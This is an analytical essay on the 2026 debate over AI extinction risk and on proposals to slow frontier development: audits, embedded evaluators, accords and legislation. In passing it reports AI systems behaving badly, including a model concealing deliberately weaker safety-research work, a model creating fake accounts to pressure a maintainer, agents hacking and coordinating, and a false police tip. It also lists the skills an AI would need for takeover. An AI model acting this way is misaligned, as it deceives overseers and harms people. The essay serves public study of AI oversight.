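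Slow adoption is somewhat reassuring for now, but it doesn't show who makes the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and whether elections and other democratic processes still influence outcomes. Economic growth would be a poor warning sign, since output could rise quickly while people lost influence. It would also help to know whether a bank or a power company could still operate for a week with its AI switched off, and whether anyone there had the authority to try.

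## The public argument of September 2026 and the proposals to slow down

The biggest public argument of 2026 about AI and extinction began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff didn't understand the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff did, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

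Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Manx Radio, Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself.

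Coxon's complaint was mostly about social processes: what staff believe and why they carry on anyway. But Axios thought the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger endorsed it. Many people then argued about whether his post was a blunder or a way of marketing fear just before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

### How likely extinction is

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, gives a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), about a 50 percent chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). He wants a pause now because he expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to last until it is too late to change course.

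Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10 percent" from an alignment scientist will take it for an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. A 2022 survey that Nolan cites gives Gold some support. The typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 percent, but the answer rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about such an outcome resulting from people losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so the second answer should have been no higher than the first.

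Still, refusing to give a number doesn't help anyone who has to decide what to do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he means a thousandth of a 10 percent risk, the figure is about 800,000, which is still a good reason for mathematicians to work on AI safety.

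A single number also leaves out what the forecaster assumes about how people will behave. One person might think the risk is 2 percent if companies are careful and 18 percent if they race, and think both are equally likely. Another might think it is 10 percent however companies behave. Both would say "10 percent", but only the first person's view is a reason to change how companies behave. Irving does list human actions among the things that affect our chances, alongside AI's abilities and motives. It would be more useful to ask every forecaster for two figures, one if developers slow down together and one if they don't.

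### Which systems are dangerous

Cal Newport, who also criticised OpenAI's July experiments, tried to pin down what Hubinger meant by "AI". Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, describes an agent as an ordinary computer program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. Millions of software developers use such agents without alarming results. In his view the dangerous ones have four further properties:

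- access to tools and information for hacking
- a language model with its guardrails removed
- few or no checks on the actions the program will carry out
- long runs without human supervision, in which the program never gives up

Newport recommends that the companies stop developing agents of this kind, and says that stopping would have "essentially zero impact" on their projected revenue. He also believes that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, because the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. But his recommendation doesn't depend on that belief, since he thinks these agents can do enormous harm without superintelligence.

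Later results count against the belief about limits. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. METR's measure of task length was also still rising fast. Newport is right that abilities remain uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task from its own work. In the same month Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently.

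An AI's uneven abilities protect people only if it is weak at skills that a dangerous system would need. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Irving thinks an AI would need just four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. None of these depends on visual perception. The July agents hacked and coordinated, and GPT-6 Astra concealed that it was doing worse work on safety research. Persuasion is the least proven of the four. During AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, but this caused no harm. None of this proves that language models will lead to superintelligence, but it is no longer reasonable to rely on their limits for protection.

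Newport's advice has held up better. His first three properties mostly describe tests, and customers wouldn't notice if those tests became safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut back their models' internet access since the summer, and both released stronger models in November. Precautions have drawbacks, including the computing power that monitoring uses. Newport doesn't consider that companies run the hacking tests to find out how dangerous a model is, and would lose that information if they abandoned the tests altogether. Better containment would remove much of the danger and keep the information.

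The fourth property is harder to give up. Customers pay for agents that can finish long jobs unsupervised, and developers use the same kind of agent in AI research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic expects to lose without recursive self-improvement, and a company that expects this won't agree that stopping has no downside.

Newport also defines the class of dangerous systems too narrowly. The model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police was small and needed no hacking tools. He cites OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of records, which found no severe incidents, as evidence that ordinary coding agents are safe. But if the true rate were one severe incident in 10 million records, a scan of 30 million would still find none about 5 percent of the time. At that incident rate, customers running 100 million tasks a day would have ten severe incidents daily.

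If the program that makes a model into an agent is as simple as Newport describes, anyone with a capable enough model can write one and leave out the checks. Restraint by Anthropic and OpenAI would then protect people only until others had comparable models, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rival states can catch up within months. Newport has identified a real choice for companies, but how long it will matter depends on how fast the capability spreads.

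### How it would happen

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, thought even Newport's category was too vague, and asked how long a run and how dangerous a set of tools he meant. Benthall prefers to break risk down as

R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. Here E is at most every human life from some early date onwards. He points out that in many stories the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists. If someone could eventually design one without AI, then AI merely brings the date forward, and governments should be spending urgently on public health and on liability for anyone who makes such a virus.

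The date a threat arrives can decide the outcome, though. Suppose it takes ten years to build the laboratories and vaccine factories that would stop an engineered virus. If AI brings the virus forward from year 15 to year 5, it arrives before the defences are ready. Benthall's recommendation would still be right, but slowing AI down would also be very valuable.

Benthall treats AI that dominates humanity for its own purposes as a separate case. He wants researchers to study where such a system would get its energy and components, whether people could sabotage the supply, and who would pay its costs. The answers would show how much time people have to react. But a formula of this kind suits floods better than opponents, because a capable agent could search for whatever people had failed to protect. Greater capability would then raise V as well as H, and studying the two separately would understate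 the risk.

### What staff want and who benefits

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarians judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, so one who thought such a universe a thousand times as valuable as humanity's whole future would accept a 90 percent chance of extinction to make it one percentage point more likely. The expected gain (0.01 × 1,000 = 10) would far exceed the expected loss (0.9).

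Coxon and Marks describe colleagues who are frightened of extinction. This doesn't fit that picture, though a company can employ both kinds of people. Staff could report in a confidential survey how large a risk they would accept, and in exchange for what. The answers of the few people who approve training runs and releases would matter most.

Others asked who gains from the warnings. In his Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He says it has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has made technical progress look like a law of nature. Journalists then assumed that the people who make the technology know best. He would rather contest this framing than the probability of extinction.

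In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the cruder charge that companies talk about extinction to sell their products, to distract from present harms or to get rules that shut out competitors. He replies that experts without ties to these companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He adds that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Alexander also argues that plots like these would be very stupid.

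Coxon's case supports Alexander. Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Together, these facts are strong evidence that the fear is sincere. They don't refute Ball, who thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth, and sincere people can still misjudge what they are building. Ball's point about inevitability fits the events less well, since within days the heads of the largest companies said progress should slow down.

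Motives matter when deciding how to respond to a warning, but they can't establish whether it is true. A company that sincerely fears extinction may still prefer rules that suit it, so its proposals need more scrutiny than its sincerity.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. The idea already had support inside the companies. TNW's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* covered a letter from staff in July, and Nolan later put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. That month Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman also thought companies might have to pace development.

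Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. AI has sped up its own development since the summer, and he thinks the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and no better aligned. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers will be able to check this forecast about AI capability by September 2027.

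He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he doesn't want to halt training. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about alignment. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If models are a year away from a critical level at twice the old pace, returning to the old pace alone would add a year.

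The first step would put evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, to verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The other two steps depend on this one because nobody can enforce a slowdown without such information. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, and by the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei says they have no power to stop anything, and METR's experience of redactions at Anthropic shows that access doesn't guarantee publication. Gabriel Weil, also writing in AI Frontiers, sees a conflict of interest when developers pick their own auditors. He would instead require liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. That could work for a disaster costing billions,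 but not for extinction, because no insurer would survive to pay the claims.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported two of the endorsements. But keeping to a limit is much harder than endorsing a slower pace. OpenAI had already begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and by December the companies' releases showed no sign that the pace had dropped.

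Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A common limit on the pace of development would tend to keep the leader ahead, which is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set it, though not an argument against having one.

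### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like such a limit. Felstead (2026) examined this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in June after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

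The threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they would win in court. A government could remove the threat by issuing guidance on what companies may agree to, or by imposing the limit itself, which would also bind companies that didn't want to take part. Until a government does one of these, companies can cite the law as a reason not to slow down together, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is their real reason.

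The White House took a different approach. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes in detail. Companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor checks them again, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved.

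On paper this would reduce structural secrecy, because an auditor who reports straight to the board doesn't depend on each layer of managers to pass on bad news. It also covers internal use, where much of the danger arises. But the companies set no limit on the pace of development, and the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The simplest check is whether each signatory names its auditor and publishes the auditor's findings.

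### What governments can already stop

The American government had shown in June that it could remove a model from the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that this took them offline worldwide. Customers regained access on 1 July. In the same month an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

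This changes who can say no to a release, which is the most important decision in the process, and the government needed no new law to do it. Compliance is easy to check in one respect, because customers can see whether a model is available, but they can't see whether its developer is still using it. They also can't see why the government objects to one model and not another. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. With the standard secret, developers can hardly learn what to fix, and voters can't tell whether officials are acting on danger, favouritism or foreign policy.

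Amodei's third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a September message from the US Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". In October, after Trump had met Xi Jinping, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments had nevertheless agreed on steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei later applauded. A hotline would speed up warnings but would not slow AI development. Felix Choussat argues in AI Frontiers that a deal needs no futuristic technology to detect cheating, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major companies. That seems technically plausible, but it would require each country to admit the other's inspectors to places full of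 commercial and military secrets.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. TNW reported that month that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The promise of alerts is more useful than the promise of testing and easier to check. After the next serious incident, the other signatories can compare when they heard about it with when the developer did. The promise of testing is almost impossible to break, because each company can decide when testing is appropriate.

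### Amodei's second essay and the bills in Congress

Amodei has long complained that lawmakers are too slow, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation based on five principles. The first three would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit meant to keep them from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and the fifth would pace progress at the frontier generally.

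The speed limit overlaps with Narayanan's proposal to regulate closed loops of self-improvement. People who disagree about whether extinction is a real danger can therefore support the same rule. Inspectors would need access to a developer's records to find out how much of its research runs without a person making decisions. As of early December, the speed limit had been outlined but not enacted.

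Amodei's second essay is also the clearest statement by a developer of the view that social processes come first. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says that careful training, good tools for looking inside models and a willingness to hold them back can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and rightly complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Amodei argues convincingly that choices change the risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept that too. They deny that any developer could make the risk small with present methods, and Hubinger, who works for Amodei, says there is no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

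Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, SiliconANGLE reported. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for a multinational treaty. Under either, the decisive choice would come before anyone builds a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. Enforcing a ban would require the same inspectors as pacing, and an agreed definition of what is banned.

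### Questions that records could answer

Much of the disagreement about companies could be settled soon, though few of the disagreements about superintelligence will be. Company policies set out who can stop a release, but a list of the times someone has used that power would be more informative. It would help to know, for example, whether an outside tester's objection has ever delayed a model. Manx Radio cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest Claude model for testing before release. If so, AISI had no chance to object.

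A developer could also publish the share of its agents' work that a monitor reads, with separate figures for training, tests and employees' use, and how often a serious alert leads someone to stop the work. Those figures would have shown before July that OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover its hacking tests.

Companies could also record how long a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to act. At OpenAI, the May warning never reached such a person, and in September the response took far longer than the detection. Drills would provide many more examples than real accidents, and an evaluator inside the company could run them unannounced.

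Lifland proposes regular reports on how much computing power safety work receives. These would be more useful if they also listed the requests that executives refused. Anthropic estimated the share in July, two months before its chief executive called for more prudence, so repeating the estimate now would show whether the share has risen since.
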